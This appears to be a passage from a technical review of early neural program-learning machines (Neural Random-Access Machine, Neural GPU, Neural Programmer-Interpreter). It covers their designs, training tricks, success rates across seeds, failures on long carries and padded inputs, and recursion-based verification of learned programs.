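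The weights p(t) can also make late steps count for little in training. If the starting weights make f equal to 0.5 at every step, the machine stops right after step 10 with a probability of only 0.001, so a correct answer at that point barely lowers the loss. The loss also does not penalize extra steps, so a slow program scores as well as a fast one. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) built a similar machine in *Adaptive Neural Compilation* and added a penalty for each step on which it does not stop.

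### Why the choice of primitives matters

Given enough steps, any universal network can compute whatever another can, so built-in pointers do not make the machine more expressive in principle. Kurach and colleagues argued that pointers matter because deep unrolled networks are hard to train, which limits the number of steps in practice. Under such a limit, the machine's primitives, the operations it can carry out directly, strongly affect which functions it can learn. Kurach and colleagues compared this to how the choice of programming language affects what a programmer can do in a very short program.

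The Neural Random-Access Machine can find item k of a linked list in fewer steps than the machine of Bunel and colleagues, which carries out one instruction per step. Their program needs four instructions for each item it passes: follow the pointer, subtract 1 from a counter, test whether the counter is zero, and jump back. With setup and output, it takes 4k + 5 steps, or 45 for the tenth item. The Neural Random-Access Machine can follow the pointer and update the counter in the same step, so it needs only a few more than k steps. Fewer steps do not guarantee a shallower network, though, because each of these steps can contain a long chain of modules.

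Kurach and colleagues thought a Neural Turing Machine was unlikely to learn the linked-list and tree tasks, because it has no natural way to store a pointer to a fixed location. They did not test this by training one, or any other architecture, on the same tasks.

### What each training aid was for

Kurach and colleagues trained the machine on input-output examples alone, using Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. With 14 modules and 20 steps, the path from the first operation to the answer can be 280 operations long. Three of the modules are constants that ignore their inputs, so a gradient can pass through at most 220 operations. A gradient that grew by half at each one would exceed the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

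Overflows of this kind occurred in training. Clipping the gradient only after backpropagation would not prevent them, because an infinite value may already have spread through the calculation. The researchers therefore limited each component of the gradient to a fixed range during backpropagation, and afterwards shrank the whole gradient if its length exceeded a second limit.

The curriculum started with small inputs, which need fewer steps, so that a wrong answer was easier to trace back to an early mistake. It raised the difficulty level, usually the length of the input, whenever the error fell below a threshold. About 65% of the examples were slightly harder than the current level. Another 25% came from the whole range up to roughly that level, and the remaining 10% came from all difficulties, so training still included easy cases as the level rose and included a few of the hardest from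 the beginning.

Gradient noise was meant for runs that begin with poor weights or get stuck early. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, a group that included Kurach and Sutskever, tested it on this machine and several other models. After computing and clipping the gradient, they added a random number to each component, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

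σ²(t) = η / (1 + t)^0.55

where t is the number of updates so far. For this machine they set η to 0.3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.55 at the first update, 0.08 after 1,000 updates and 0.04 after 10,000. They suggested that the noise makes training explore more of the possible weights before it settles. Clipping was crucial here too, probably because very large gradients drown out the noise.

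The entropy bonus addressed another way of getting stuck, in which the controller commits to a choice too soon. Entropy, H = −Σ p·log p, is high when probability is spread across options and zero when it is all on one. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the entropy of the controller's choices from the loss, which rewarded the controller for spreading probability across its options. Without this reward, an early mistake can be hard to undo because the slope of a softmax shrinks as one option comes to dominate. For a choice between two options, the slope is 0.25 when they are equally likely but only about 0.001 when one has a probability of 0.999. The bonus shrank during training so that the choices could become sharp by the end.

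The probabilities in a distribution should add up to 1, but rounding errors can make the total drift over many operations. The total of a two-argument module's output is the product of its arguments' totals, so if both arguments add up to 1 + ε, the output adds up to about 1 + 2ε, which doubles the error. A rounding error of 6·10^−8, typical of 32-bit numbers, could grow to about 1 after 24 such modules in a row. The researchers therefore renormalised the distributions at several points in the machine, dividing each by its sum.

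The last aid kept the logarithms in the loss and the entropy from becoming infinite. If the machine gives a cell's correct value a probability of zero, the loss term −log 0 is infinite, and that single cell can ruin an update. Replacing log x with log(max(x, ε)), for a small constant ε, caps the loss. But the gradient through this term is zero when x is below ε, so the cell provides no direct signal for raising a very small probability.

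### Ten tasks, five of them easy

Programmers already know good algorithms for all the tasks in the experiments. Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever wrote in the magazine *ERCIM News* that an architecture able to learn sophisticated algorithms should also be able to learn solutions, or approximations, for problems with no known algorithm. The table gives the results of the best models. The error is the share of wrong cells among those the machine was supposed to change, and "perfect" means no errors on inputs up to size 50. Memory limits prevented tests on larger inputs.

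| Task | What the machine must do | Largest training size | Training error | Larger inputs | Effect of discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Return element k of an array | 20 | 0 | Perfect | None |
| Increment | Add 1 to every element | 15 | 0 | Perfect | None |
| Copy | Copy an array to a given address | 15 | 0 | Perfect | None |
| Reverse | Copy an array in reverse order | 15 | 0 | Perfect | None |
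| Swap | Exchange two elements | 20 | 0 | Perfect | None |
| Permutation | Reorder one array as another specifies | 6 | 0 | Almost perfect | None |
| ListK | Find the value of item k in a linked list | 10 | 0 | Strong | Error of 70% or more |
| ListSearch | Find the first list item with a given value | 6 | 0 | Weak | Error of 70% or more |
| Merge | Merge two sorted arrays | 10 in total | 1% | Weak | Error of 70% or more |
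| WalkBST | Follow a path of left and right turns down a binary tree | 10 | 0.3% | Strong | Error of 70% or more |

Kurach and colleagues called the first five tasks easy because many combinations of training settings brought the error to zero or close to it. They checked the discretised circuits for Copy and Increment by hand and confirmed that both work for arrays of any length, given enough memory and steps. The larger inputs needed more memory and steps but no further training.

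In one Copy run, the machine had 12 cells and had to copy five numbers from cells 1–5 to cells 6–10. One register held 5, the distance between the two arrays, and two others kept track of the position in the first array. From the second step on, the controller produced the same circuit at every step, which read a number, added 5 to its address and wrote the number to the resulting address. The program was correct but wasteful, because the position advanced only every second step and the machine wrote each number twice, which the loss did not penalize.

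The easy tasks required very little learned control flow. For Increment, the controller used one circuit throughout. For Access, Copy and Reverse, only the first step used a different circuit, and for Swap the controller alternated between two circuits. Four of the hard tasks require decisions that depend on the data. The machine has to stop following a list after k items or when it finds the right value, compare the next elements of two arrays, or turn left or right in a tree. Permutation is the only hard task that can be solved without such decisions, and the only one whose solution still worked after discretisation. This pattern suggests that learned control flow was the harder part, although the experiments did not isolate its effect.

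### Failures on the hard tasks

The hard tasks required an extensive random search for good training settings. Most combinations never got past the first level of the curriculum, and their error stayed at 50% to 70%. The curriculum could not help these runs because they were already training on its easiest examples. Runs that did make progress were unstable, and their error often jumped from a few percent to as much as 70% within a single epoch (one round of training). This is possibly because a small change in the weights can switch a nearly tied choice, and the controller uses the same weights at every step, so the change affects the whole program.

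Even with the best settings, usually only about 11% of random seeds reached zero error on the hard tasks. Without gradient noise, the figure was about 1%. Neelakantan and colleagues gave more detailed results for ListK, using the three best combinations of settings and the same 100 seeds for each:

| Share of seeds that solved ListK | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
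| Without gradient noise | 1% | 0% | 3% | 1.3% |
| With gradient noise | 5% | 22% | 7% | 11.3% |

Noise raised the number of successes from 4 to 34 in 300 runs. At these average rates, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 25 runs with noise and about 224 without. The setting that worked best with noise never succeeded without it, so a search for settings without noise would have rejected it. These rates exclude the computation used in the earlier search, which discarded most combinations of settings. Neither study reported a similar comparison for the other training aids on this machine, so the contribution of each is unknown.

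Even when training succeeded, the machine did not always learn a rule that worked at every length. On ListSearch, it made no errors on lists of up to six items but did poorly on longer ones. This happened even though the researchers had blocked one shortcut, scanning every memory cell instead of following the list, by filling the unused memory with random values.

Discretisation caused the most damage. The published error rates came from soft execution, which replaced distributions with their most probable values only once, in the final memory. The discretised machine makes a hard choice at every step, which can produce a different answer. Suppose that at each of five steps the controller gives a weight of 0.6 to moving a pointer forward by one and 0.4 to leaving it in place. In the soft machine, the most probable final position is three cells ahead, with a probability of 0.35. The discretised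 machine moves forward every time and ends five cells ahead. If three was the right answer, the soft machine counts as correct even though the program it appears to contain is wrong.

Kurach and colleagues suggested penalizing entropy late in training, the reverse of the early bonus, to push the machine towards definite values. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) gives another reason to prefer them. Its memory machine finds a stored record by checking whether a counter had a particular value when the machine made the record. The result of a blurred comparison would also depend on how far apart the two values are. Longer inputs produce distances that never occurred in training, so the training examples would not determine how the controller should respond to them.

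Bunel and colleagues showed that, at least in their similar machine, the difficulty with ListK was not a lack of suitable weights. They wrote a compiler that translates a program into the controller's weights, with one row of each weight matrix for every line of code. It turned their ten-line program for ListK into a working controller without training. They used such compiled programs as starting weights, so gradient descent only had to adapt a correct program to the data instead of finding one. Silva (2026), in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, avoided the search differently. He used full execution traces to train a register machine with fixed operations, and tested it with hard choices. Kurach and colleagues had concluded that standard optimisers struggle when they have to backpropagate through the whole execution of a program,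 and that a method able to search a simpler, more abstract space would probably do better.

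## The Neural GPU, 2015–2017: a simpler machine that still needed many restarts

A Neural Turing Machine runs its program one step at a time, so a long computation unrolls into a very deep network. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) blamed this depth for much of the difficulty of training such machines. Their alternative, the Neural GPU, has no heads, pointers or separate controller. A small set of weights updates the whole memory at once, much as a graphics processor (GPU) applies one instruction to many pieces of data. The Neural GPU appeared in the same month as the Neural Random-Access Machine, which Sutskever also worked on.

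### One update for the whole state

The state s is a grid of n × 4 positions, where n is the number of input symbols, and each position holds a vector of 24 numbers. At the start, the first column contains one vector for each input symbol. The other three columns contain zeros and serve as working space. The network updates the grid with a convolutional gated recurrent unit:

s_new = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

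u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′)

r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, σ is the logistic sigmoid, and the U's and B's hold the weights. The symbol ∗ denotes convolution, a weighted sum over each position and its eight neighbours, with the same weights everywhere in the grid. The update gate u sets how much of its old content each entry keeps, and the reset gate r sets how much of the old content goes into the proposed new content.

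The network applies two of these units, which have different weights, one after the other, and repeats the pair n times. It then reads one output symbol from each position in the first column. The network has about 30,000 weights regardless of n.

Each new value depends only on nearby values from the previous update, so a processor can compute all positions at once. Two 20-bit numbers and the symbol between them fill 41 positions, so they require 82 sequential updates. Schoolbook multiplication of the same numbers takes 400 single-bit products, which a machine with one read head would have to compute one after another. The Neural GPU's total work grows with the square of the input length, but its depth grows only in proportion to the length. Kaiser and Sutskever compared the network to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one local rule. Such automata can multiply two numbers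 in a number of steps proportional to their length, so Kaiser and Sutskever had reason to think this depth was enough for multiplication.

The design gives up learned control flow. The input length fixes the number of steps, and the same two units run at every step, so the network never decides which operation to run or when to stop. Kaiser and Sutskever still described it as Turing-complete, and others supported this with the same comparison to cellular automata. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* points out that the proofs for cellular automata assume an unlimited number of cells, while the Neural GPU has only as many as its input provides. Padding the input with blank symbols adds cells, but there is no general way to know in advance how many a computation will need.

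### Parameter-sharing relaxation and the rest of the recipe

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on 10,000 random input-output examples for each length up to 20 bits. They moved on to numbers one bit longer each time the network got more than about 90% of answers at the current length completely right. A fifth of the training batches instead used a random length between 1 and 20 bits.

The main new technique was parameter-sharing relaxation. The network starts with six copies of its weights and cycles through them, so steps 1 and 7 use the same copy. An extra term in the loss penalizes each weight's distance from its average across the six copies. This penalty starts small and grows every time the curriculum advances. By the time training reaches the longest inputs, the copies are close together, so the researchers replace them with their average and continue training with that single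 set.

The network can therefore carry out different operations at different steps for a while, which makes it more expressive than the final version. This probably helps because a change that corrects one step no longer alters all the others. Kaiser and Sutskever called relaxation crucial for multiplication. Almost all runs that used it fitted the training data. Without it, the network had trouble fitting even the training examples, and the few models that did fit them failed on longer inputs.

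Kaiser and Sutskever also changed the gates. An ordinary sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so they stretched it to 1.2σ(x) − 0.1 and cut the result off at 0 and 1. A gate that stays at 0.999 keeps 92% of a stored value over the 82 updates for 20-bit numbers, which is good enough in training. Over the 8,002 updates for 2,000-bit numbers, it keeps only 0.03%, while a gate at exactly 1 keeps the whole value. They found that the cutoff helped only slightly, but this kind of change played a much larger role in later experiments.

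Dropout sets a random share of the values in a network to zero during training, which discourages the network from relying on any single value. Earlier researchers had found that it harmed recurrent connections, and all of the Neural GPU's connections are recurrent. A small dropout rate of 6% to 13.5% still improved generalisation, and no model learned to multiply 2,000-bit numbers without it. The last addition to training was gradient noise, scaled by the share of wrong answers so that it disappeared once a model made no errors.

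### How many runs succeeded

The best Neural GPUs made no errors when tested on adding and multiplying numbers of up to 2,000 bits, 100 times the longest training length. Kaiser and Sutskever also tested a recurrent network with a soft stack, and the best of its 729 runs added 88% of 100-bit pairs correctly but failed on all 200-bit pairs. An LSTM with attention (a soft lookup over the input) added 73% of 25-bit pairs correctly and could not fit the training examples for multiplication, although it had about 200,000 weights.

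Each Neural GPU result was the best of 729 runs, because Kaiser and Sutskever tried every combination of three values for six training settings. Every run also had its own random seed. Many of the resulting models worked on 40-bit or even 200-bit inputs, but usually only "a few" worked on 2,000-bit inputs. Because the seed and the settings changed together, these counts do not show how often a good combination of settings would fail on an unlucky seed. Averaging the outputs of five models almost always gave perfect results on the binary tasks, which suggests that different runs made different mistakes.

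Neelakantan and colleagues trained models to multiply 20-bit numbers and tested them on 200-bit numbers in an experiment of 7,290 trials. Without gradient noise, 28 models had an error below 1%, compared with 58 with noise. If noise made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 500 such experiments. At least 98% of the runs with noise still had an error of 1% or more.

The noise shrank on the same schedule as for the Neural Random-Access Machine, but with η = 1 instead of 0.3, so its standard deviation was about 1.8 times as large. The study tested similar schedules on three more kinds of network: a plain 20-layer network that classifies handwritten digits; the End-To-End Memory Network, which answers questions about a text by softly selecting relevant passages; and the Neural Programmer, which answers questions about tables by softly choosing among built-in operations.

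| Model and condition | Measure | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-layer network, simple random starting weights | Average accuracy | 43.1% | 52.7% |
| 20-layer network, all starting weights zero | Best accuracy | 11.4% | 94.5% |
| 20-layer network, carefully scaled starting weights | Average accuracy | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Memory network, trained in one stage | Validation error | 19.5% | 16.6% |
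| Memory network, trained in two stages | Validation error | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Neural Programmer, tables with one column | Perfect runs out of 216 | 1 | 9 |
| Neural GPU, binary multiplication | Models with error below 1% | 28 | 58 |

Gradient noise helped most when training began badly. In the 20-layer network, carefully scaled starting weights removed its advantage, and tighter gradient clipping alone cut the average gain from about 10 points to 2. Two-stage training, in which the first stage supplies better starting weights for the second, also removed the advantage in the memory network. Noise did not help a five-layer network. *Langevin algorithms for very deep Neural Networks with application to image classification* (2022) likewise reports no gain from noisy gradients in shallow networks and larger gains in deeper ones.

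### Fitting the examples and generalising from them

In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) tested the parts of the recipe more systematically. They ran each version of the network with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks and counted the runs in which fewer than 1% of answers had any wrong digits. The number of filters is the length of the vector at each grid position.

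| Version | Fitted training data, 24 filters | Fitted training data, 128 filters | Worked on longer inputs, 24 filters | Worked on longer inputs, 128 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Neural GPU | 70% | 99% | 41% | 53% |
| One copy of the weights (no relaxation) | 67% | 77% | 44% | 62% |
| With gradient noise | 72% | 100% | 43% | 53% |
| Without dropout | 83% | 100% | 35% | 46% |
| Without cutoffs | 58% | 99% | 29% | 45% |

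Relaxation helped the larger network fit its training examples, as Kaiser and Sutskever had found, but the runs without it generalised at least as often. Each figure comes from about 195 runs, so the nine-point difference at 128 filters could be due to chance. Dropout made the training examples harder to fit but improved results on longer inputs. A technique that helps a network fit its training examples may therefore do nothing to help it generalise.

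Gradient noise made almost no difference here. Price and colleagues also noticed that the code released for the original Neural GPU had the noise switched off, although the paper had described it as important. Neelakantan and colleagues had counted successes on multiplication, a hard task, across a wide range of settings, many of them poor. But Price and colleagues averaged over 13 tasks, including easier ones, with settings that already worked fairly well. Noise may mainly help runs with bad settings or starting weights.

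Larger networks were more reliable. Price and colleagues used up to 512 filters. Even 128 filters needed more than the graphics processor's 12 gigabytes of memory, so they had to move intermediate results out of it. But size alone did not solve decimal multiplication, which Kaiser and Sutskever had failed to train. Networks with 128 or 256 filters could not fit the training examples, and a network with 512 fit them but failed on longer numbers.

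A curriculum over number bases worked better. The researchers trained the network to multiply in base 2, then base 4, then base 10, which succeeded for all three network sizes. Going straight from base 2 to base 10 failed with 128 filters and was unreliable with more. Using base 5 as the middle step worked for the two larger networks but not reliably for the smallest. Even a network with enough capacity therefore needed the right sequence of examples, and using base 4 instead of base 5 helped about as much as doubling the number of filters from 128 to 256.

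A curriculum can help a network fit its training data without helping it generalise, as happened with multiplying three binary numbers. When trained directly on this task, the network failed even on the training examples. Training it on two numbers and then switching to three lowered the training error, but it got every longer test wrong. It began to generalise only when the number of factors varied at random from one example to the next. On expressions that mixed all four arithmetic operations, a network trained on expressions 41 symbols long solved 30% of those with 201 symbols.

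### A smaller network that trained in minutes

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, simplified the Neural GPU and its training. Their network has one column instead of four, with 96 numbers per position, and applies one unit n times instead of two units in turn. They dropped relaxation and the curriculum, trained on all lengths at once, and used a learning rate about five times higher than usual.

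The researchers replaced the tanh and sigmoid functions with piecewise-linear versions that reach their limits exactly. These have a constant slope between the limits and zero slope beyond them, so a unit whose input strays too far stops learning. To prevent this, the researchers added a small penalty whenever a unit's input went beyond 0.9 in either direction. With the smooth functions, the network fitted the training data easily but did poorly on longer inputs, perhaps because small errors in the gates build up over many steps. With the piecewise-linear functions but no penalty, training was unstable and never settled at 100% accuracy.

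Freivalds and Liepins also added diagonal gates. In the original network, a gate can hold a value unchanged in place, but moving the value to another position means recomputing it at every step. Diagonal gates let a third of the entries at each position copy from the left neighbour and another third from the right. A value can then move across the grid unchanged, which helps when the network has to combine digits from opposite ends of the input. Training without these gates was slower and less stable.

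On binary multiplication, all five runs of the new network came close to 100% accuracy on 200-bit numbers after training on 20-bit numbers. They reached 99% accuracy in about 800 training steps, which took less than 15 minutes, while only some runs of the original network reached 90%. The new network also learned decimal multiplication without a curriculum over bases, once the researchers wrote each digit as four bits and doubled the number of values per position. After training on five-digit numbers, two of five runs had an error below 1% on 50-digit numbers.

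These percentages are the share of bits that were correct, which is a much easier standard than getting the whole answer right. For 2,000-bit numbers, the input and output each have 4,001 positions, so 99% accuracy means about 40 wrong symbols per answer. Freivalds and Liepins wrote in their introduction that all their models stayed below 1% error at 100 times the training length, but their detailed results show this for only two of the five. Even the best model got at least one bit wrong in 19 of 1,024 answers at that length. Most of the models also made a few mistakes on short inputs, sometimes on examples from the training set.

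### Long carries and padded zeros

A stricter count does not help if the test examples are too easy. In binary addition, a column passes a carry on only when one of its bits is 1 and the other is 0. This happens half the time in random numbers, so a carry crosses k columns with probability 2^−k. In a random 2,000-bit sum, the longest carry usually crosses only about nine columns, and 10,000 random 20-bit sums contain dozens of carries at least that long. The 2,000-bit addition test therefore used much longer numbers than the training data but rarely needed a longer carry.

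Price and colleagues built sums with long carries and found that the networks usually failed once a carry crossed more than about 20 binary digits. Adding such sums to the training data did not solve the problem. Since the training numbers had 20 digits, the networks learned to handle carries across 20 digits but not 30.

They then trained a decimal addition model with 1,121 seeds and measured the carry length at which each model began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the models, that length was between 7 and 9 digits. Another 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. Fewer than one in 200,000 random 100-digit sums contains a carry that crosses seven or more columns, so a random test could hardly distinguish the two groups. Getting one of the better models with 95% probability would take 53 runs, and identifying it would take a test with long carries. Price and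 colleagues roughly extrapolated that it would take 200 million runs to get a model that could carry across 1,000 digits.

Multiplication failed in stranger ways. A model with an error below 1% on random 100-digit numbers computed 2 × 2 correctly, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers when they were padded this way. Models trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several models could remove these mistakes. Averaging could not fix the failures on long carries, because all the models had them.

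These networks had learned a procedure that gives the correct product or sum for almost all random numbers, so random tests at any practical length would have missed its errors. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that the Neural GPU is reliable on structured inputs up to no more than 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication. Papazov and colleagues therefore test numbers made of one repeated digit as well as random ones in their 2026 work on exact learning.

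Structured tests do not always expose a failure. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested Transformers on at least 500 sums for each carry length up to 20. The models, trained partly on their own answers to longer problems, were nearly perfect at every carry length when they wrote the last digit first. When they wrote the first digit first, accuracy fell to 80% on the longest carries. The small Transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) were also generally accurate on hard carries after training on random sums, but less so when adding three or four numbers than when adding two.

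Testing every possible input is feasible when inputs are very short. Four-bit addition has only 256 input pairs, while 20-bit addition has about a trillion. *NCPU* (2026) describes a network that adds numbers by applying a local rule across a grid. Of 13 trained four-bit adders, 11 gave the correct sum for every pair.

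## The Neural Programmer-Interpreter, 2015–2017: training on every step of the program

The Neural Turing Machine, the Neural Random-Access Machine and the Neural GPU all learned from problems and answers, so training had to find an algorithm as well as the weights that carry it out. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) supplied the algorithm by training the network on execution traces, which record every call a program makes. The network only had to learn to make the same calls in the same situations.

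### A shared core, a library of programs and a call stack

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) divides a task into subprograms. For example, a program for adding long numbers calls a program that adds one column, which may call another that writes a carry. A single LSTM, called the core, executes all of them. Its input includes an embedding, a list of trained numbers that identifies the program being run. Adding a program to the library therefore requires a new embedding but no new network.

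At each step, the core also receives the program's arguments, which are three whole numbers, and an observation of its surroundings. An encoder turns both into a list of numbers, s. The encoder depends on the task, since a row of digits and a photograph need different treatment. The core then updates its hidden state h:

h(t) = LSTM(h(t−1), p(t), s(t))

where p is the embedding of the current program. From the new hidden state, the network computes three outputs: the probability r that the current program should end, a key k for the next program, and the arguments for that program. Each program in the library has a key of its own, and the one that best matches k runs next.

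Before a subprogram starts, the network saves the caller's hidden state and embedding on a call stack and resets the hidden state to zero. When r exceeds 0.5, the current program ends and the network restores the caller's state from the stack. A program called ACT carries out elementary actions, such as moving a pointer or writing a digit, and its arguments specify which action to take. The external memory is a scratch pad that the network reads and writes through pointers.

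These choices are all discrete. The NPI runs one program at a time and writes one digit in one cell, so its addresses are not blurred and its programs need no discretisation after training. Gradient descent can still train it because the trace supplies the correct next program at every step, so no gradient has to pass through the choice.

### Adding 96 and 125

For addition, the scratch pad has four rows, for the two input numbers, the carries and the output. Each row has a pointer, and all four pointers start in the rightmost column. The core receives only the four digits under the pointers. The main program, ADD, alternates between ADD1, which adds the digits in the current column, and LSHIFT, which moves the pointers one column left.

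The units digits of 96 + 125 are 6 and 5. ADD1 writes a 1 in the output row and calls CARRY, which moves the carry pointer left, writes a 1 and moves the pointer back. LSHIFT then moves to the tens column, where 9, 2 and the carry make 12. ADD1 writes a 2 and calls CARRY again. In the hundreds column, 0, 1 and the carry make 2, so ADD1 writes a 2 without calling CARRY. After a last LSHIFT, ADD ends with 221 in the output row. The run takes nine program calls, including ADD itself, and 21 elementary actions.

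Each column presents one of only 200 cases, since there are 100 pairs of digits and the carry is 0 or 1, and this holds even for 3,000-digit numbers. With longer numbers, ADD just repeats the same steps more times.

### How traces change the optimisation problem

Reed and de Freitas trained the network to maximise the probability of the correct trace. The logarithm of this probability splits into a sum over steps, and each step splits into three predictions:

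log P(trace) = Σ_t [log P(next program) + log P(arguments) + log P(end or continue)]

All three depend on the hidden state h(t). Suppose the core has just written the units digit of 96 + 125 and gives CARRY a probability of only 0.3. The loss at that step includes −log 0.3, or 1.2, and the gradient directly raises the probability of CARRY. With input-output supervision, a missing carry would show up only as the answer 211 instead of 221, and the error would have to be traced to one of about 20 actions during training.

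Traces also shorten the path that the gradient has to follow. Every call starts with a hidden state of zero, so each subprogram can learn from its own part of the trace, in parallel with the others. Bubble sort, for example, sweeps through an array repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Sorting 20 numbers takes 1,560 pointer moves as well as the swaps, but no single program in the hierarchy directly makes more than a few dozen calls. The total work grows with the square of the array's length, but the longest sequence that backpropagation has to cover grows only linearly.

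Predicting each step is an easy problem by the standards of the earlier machines, but the predictions have to be almost perfect. During training, the network always continues from the correct state, even after a wrong prediction. When it runs alone, nothing corrects its mistakes. If it made each of the 1,560 pointer moves correctly with 99.9% probability, independently of the others, it would make all of them correctly only 21% of the time.

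Some subprograms are harder to learn than others, so Reed and de Freitas used an adaptive curriculum. Every 1,000 training steps, they measured the average prediction error for each program, then drew more examples of the programs with the largest errors. This worked much better than their best hand-designed curriculum. *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) measured the effect of similar sampling in a modified NPI trained by reinforcement learning. Across 100 runs per setting, this sampling raised the share of successful runs from 7% to 31% without an easy-to-hard curriculum and from 49% to 91% with a gradual one.

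### Sorting and addition

Reed and de Freitas compared the NPI with sequence-to-sequence LSTMs, which read a problem and output its answer symbol by symbol. The training set for sorting had 64 examples for each array length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in total. The NPI learned to sort arrays of up to about 60 numbers, while the LSTM failed beyond 25. When all the arrays had 20 numbers, the NPI sorted almost perfectly after 8 examples, and the LSTM needed more than 250.

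Comparing the number of training examples overstates the NPI's advantage over the LSTM, because each NPI example contains far more information. Eight traces of a 20-number sort include about 12,500 labelled pointer moves, whereas 250 sorted arrays contain 5,000 labelled digits. The NPI also had an extra pointer that advanced after each sweep and served as a counter, and a signal for when a pointer reached either end of the array. The NPI therefore needs fewer examples than the LSTM, but not necessarily less supervision. Reed and de Freitas had set out to test training on fewer but much richer examples.

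The NPI learned addition from 32 examples of each length from 1 to 20 digits, and it made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence LSTM could reliably predict only one or two digits. A second version of the LSTM received the two numbers side by side, last digit first, and output each digit of the sum immediately. With twice as many training examples as the NPI, it worked up to just over 2,000 digits. A third version received the same aligned digits but had to read all of them before answering, and it barely got past five. Much of the NPI's advantage in addition therefore comes from having the relevant digits available at each step, which also helps a simpler network.

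One NPI also learned three tasks together, with 21 subprograms in all. The tasks were addition, sorting, and moving a virtual camera around a 3D model of a car in 15-degree steps until it reached a given view. The shared network got 97% of 10-digit sums right, compared with 100% for a network trained on addition alone. It did as well as separate networks at sorting five-number arrays and slightly better on the cars. Reed and de Freitas then added a program that finds the largest number in an array by sorting it and moving to the right-hand end. They froze the core and trained only the embeddings of two new programs. The network learned the new task perfectly, with no loss on the old ones.

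### Recursion as a way to forget the length

On arrays of 60 numbers or more, the NPI swept its pointers the wrong distance. The program for a sweep has to call the same subprogram once for each pair of neighbouring numbers, so on a longer array its hidden state passes through more steps than it did in training. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, suspected that the network had learned to rely on irrelevant features of its training examples, such as their length. A network trained on arrays of up to 20 numbers can learn when to stop from the number of steps it has taken, rather than from reaching the end of the array.

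Their remedy was recursion, in which a program calls itself on a smaller version of the problem. In the original traces, ADD calls ADD1 and LSHIFT repeatedly until no digits remain. In the recursive traces, ADD calls ADD1 and LSHIFT once and then calls ADD. The new call starts with a hidden state of zero, so it has no record of the earlier columns and the rest of the sum looks like a new problem. The elementary actions stay the same. The NPI already allowed a program to call itself, so Cai and colleagues mainly had to rewrite the traces and could leave the architecture almost unchanged.

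The recursion has to cover every loop whose length depends on the input. Bubble sort has three of these: the repeated sweeps, the steps within a sweep, and the steps that take the pointers back to the start. Cai and colleagues trained three versions of the network on 100 arrays of two numbers each. On arrays of three, the version without recursion sorted 6.7% correctly, and a version with recursion only between sweeps sorted 23%. Both failed completely on arrays of eight. The fully recursive version sorted every test array, up to 90 numbers. An array of two has only one pair of neighbours, so a trace without recursion never shows a sweep continuing to a second pair. In the fully recursive version, the program that compares a pair then calls itself, and it ends immediately if it has reached the end of the array, so even a two-number trace includes both a comparison and a stop.

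The other tasks were topological sort, which puts items in an order that respects their dependencies, and quicksort, which splits an array around one of its values and sorts the two parts separately.

| Task | Training traces | Without recursion | With full recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 sums of up to 3 digits | Correct up to 5,000 digits | Correct up to 5,000 digits |
| Addition | 5 one-digit sums | Failed on long sums made of these pairs | Correct on long sums made of these pairs |
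| Bubble sort | 100 arrays of 2 numbers | 6.7% at length 3, 0% at 8 | 100% up to length 90 |
| Topological sort | 6 graphs of 5 or 7 items | Correct up to 120 items | Correct up to 120 items |
| Topological sort | 1 graph of 5 items | 6.7% at 5 items, 0% at 8 | 100% up to 70 items |
| Quicksort | 4 arrays of 5 numbers | 100% at length 7, 30% at 20, 0% at 70 | 100% up to length 70 |

Recursion made no visible difference on addition or topological sort when the training set was large enough. It helped when there were very few traces, and on the sorting tasks. The percentages come from 30 random problems per size, so even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9.5%. Random tests had already missed the Neural GPU's errors on long carries.

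### Proving that a trained network is correct

Recursion let Cai and colleagues verify a learned program instead of only testing it on random inputs. Each call to a recursive program takes a small, fixed number of steps, starts from the same hidden state and receives observations from a finite set, so only a finite number of input sequences can occur within a call, however large the whole problem is. Cai and colleagues listed these sequences and checked that the network's output matched the correct program's at every step. If every possible call behaves correctly, so does a computation made of any number of calls. Without recursion, the hidden state carries over from step to step through the whole problem, so a longer input can always produce a sequence that nobody has checked.

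The check for addition required 20,181 sums. A column can hold 100 pairs of digits with a carry of 0 or 1, and the column to its left can hold another 100 pairs, giving 20,000 combinations. The other 181 cases cover the leftmost column, which has no column to its left. The check assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, although Cai and colleagues noted that a slightly larger set would remove these restrictions. The network passed, so unlike the Neural GPU, it handles a carry across 1,000 digits as reliably as across one.

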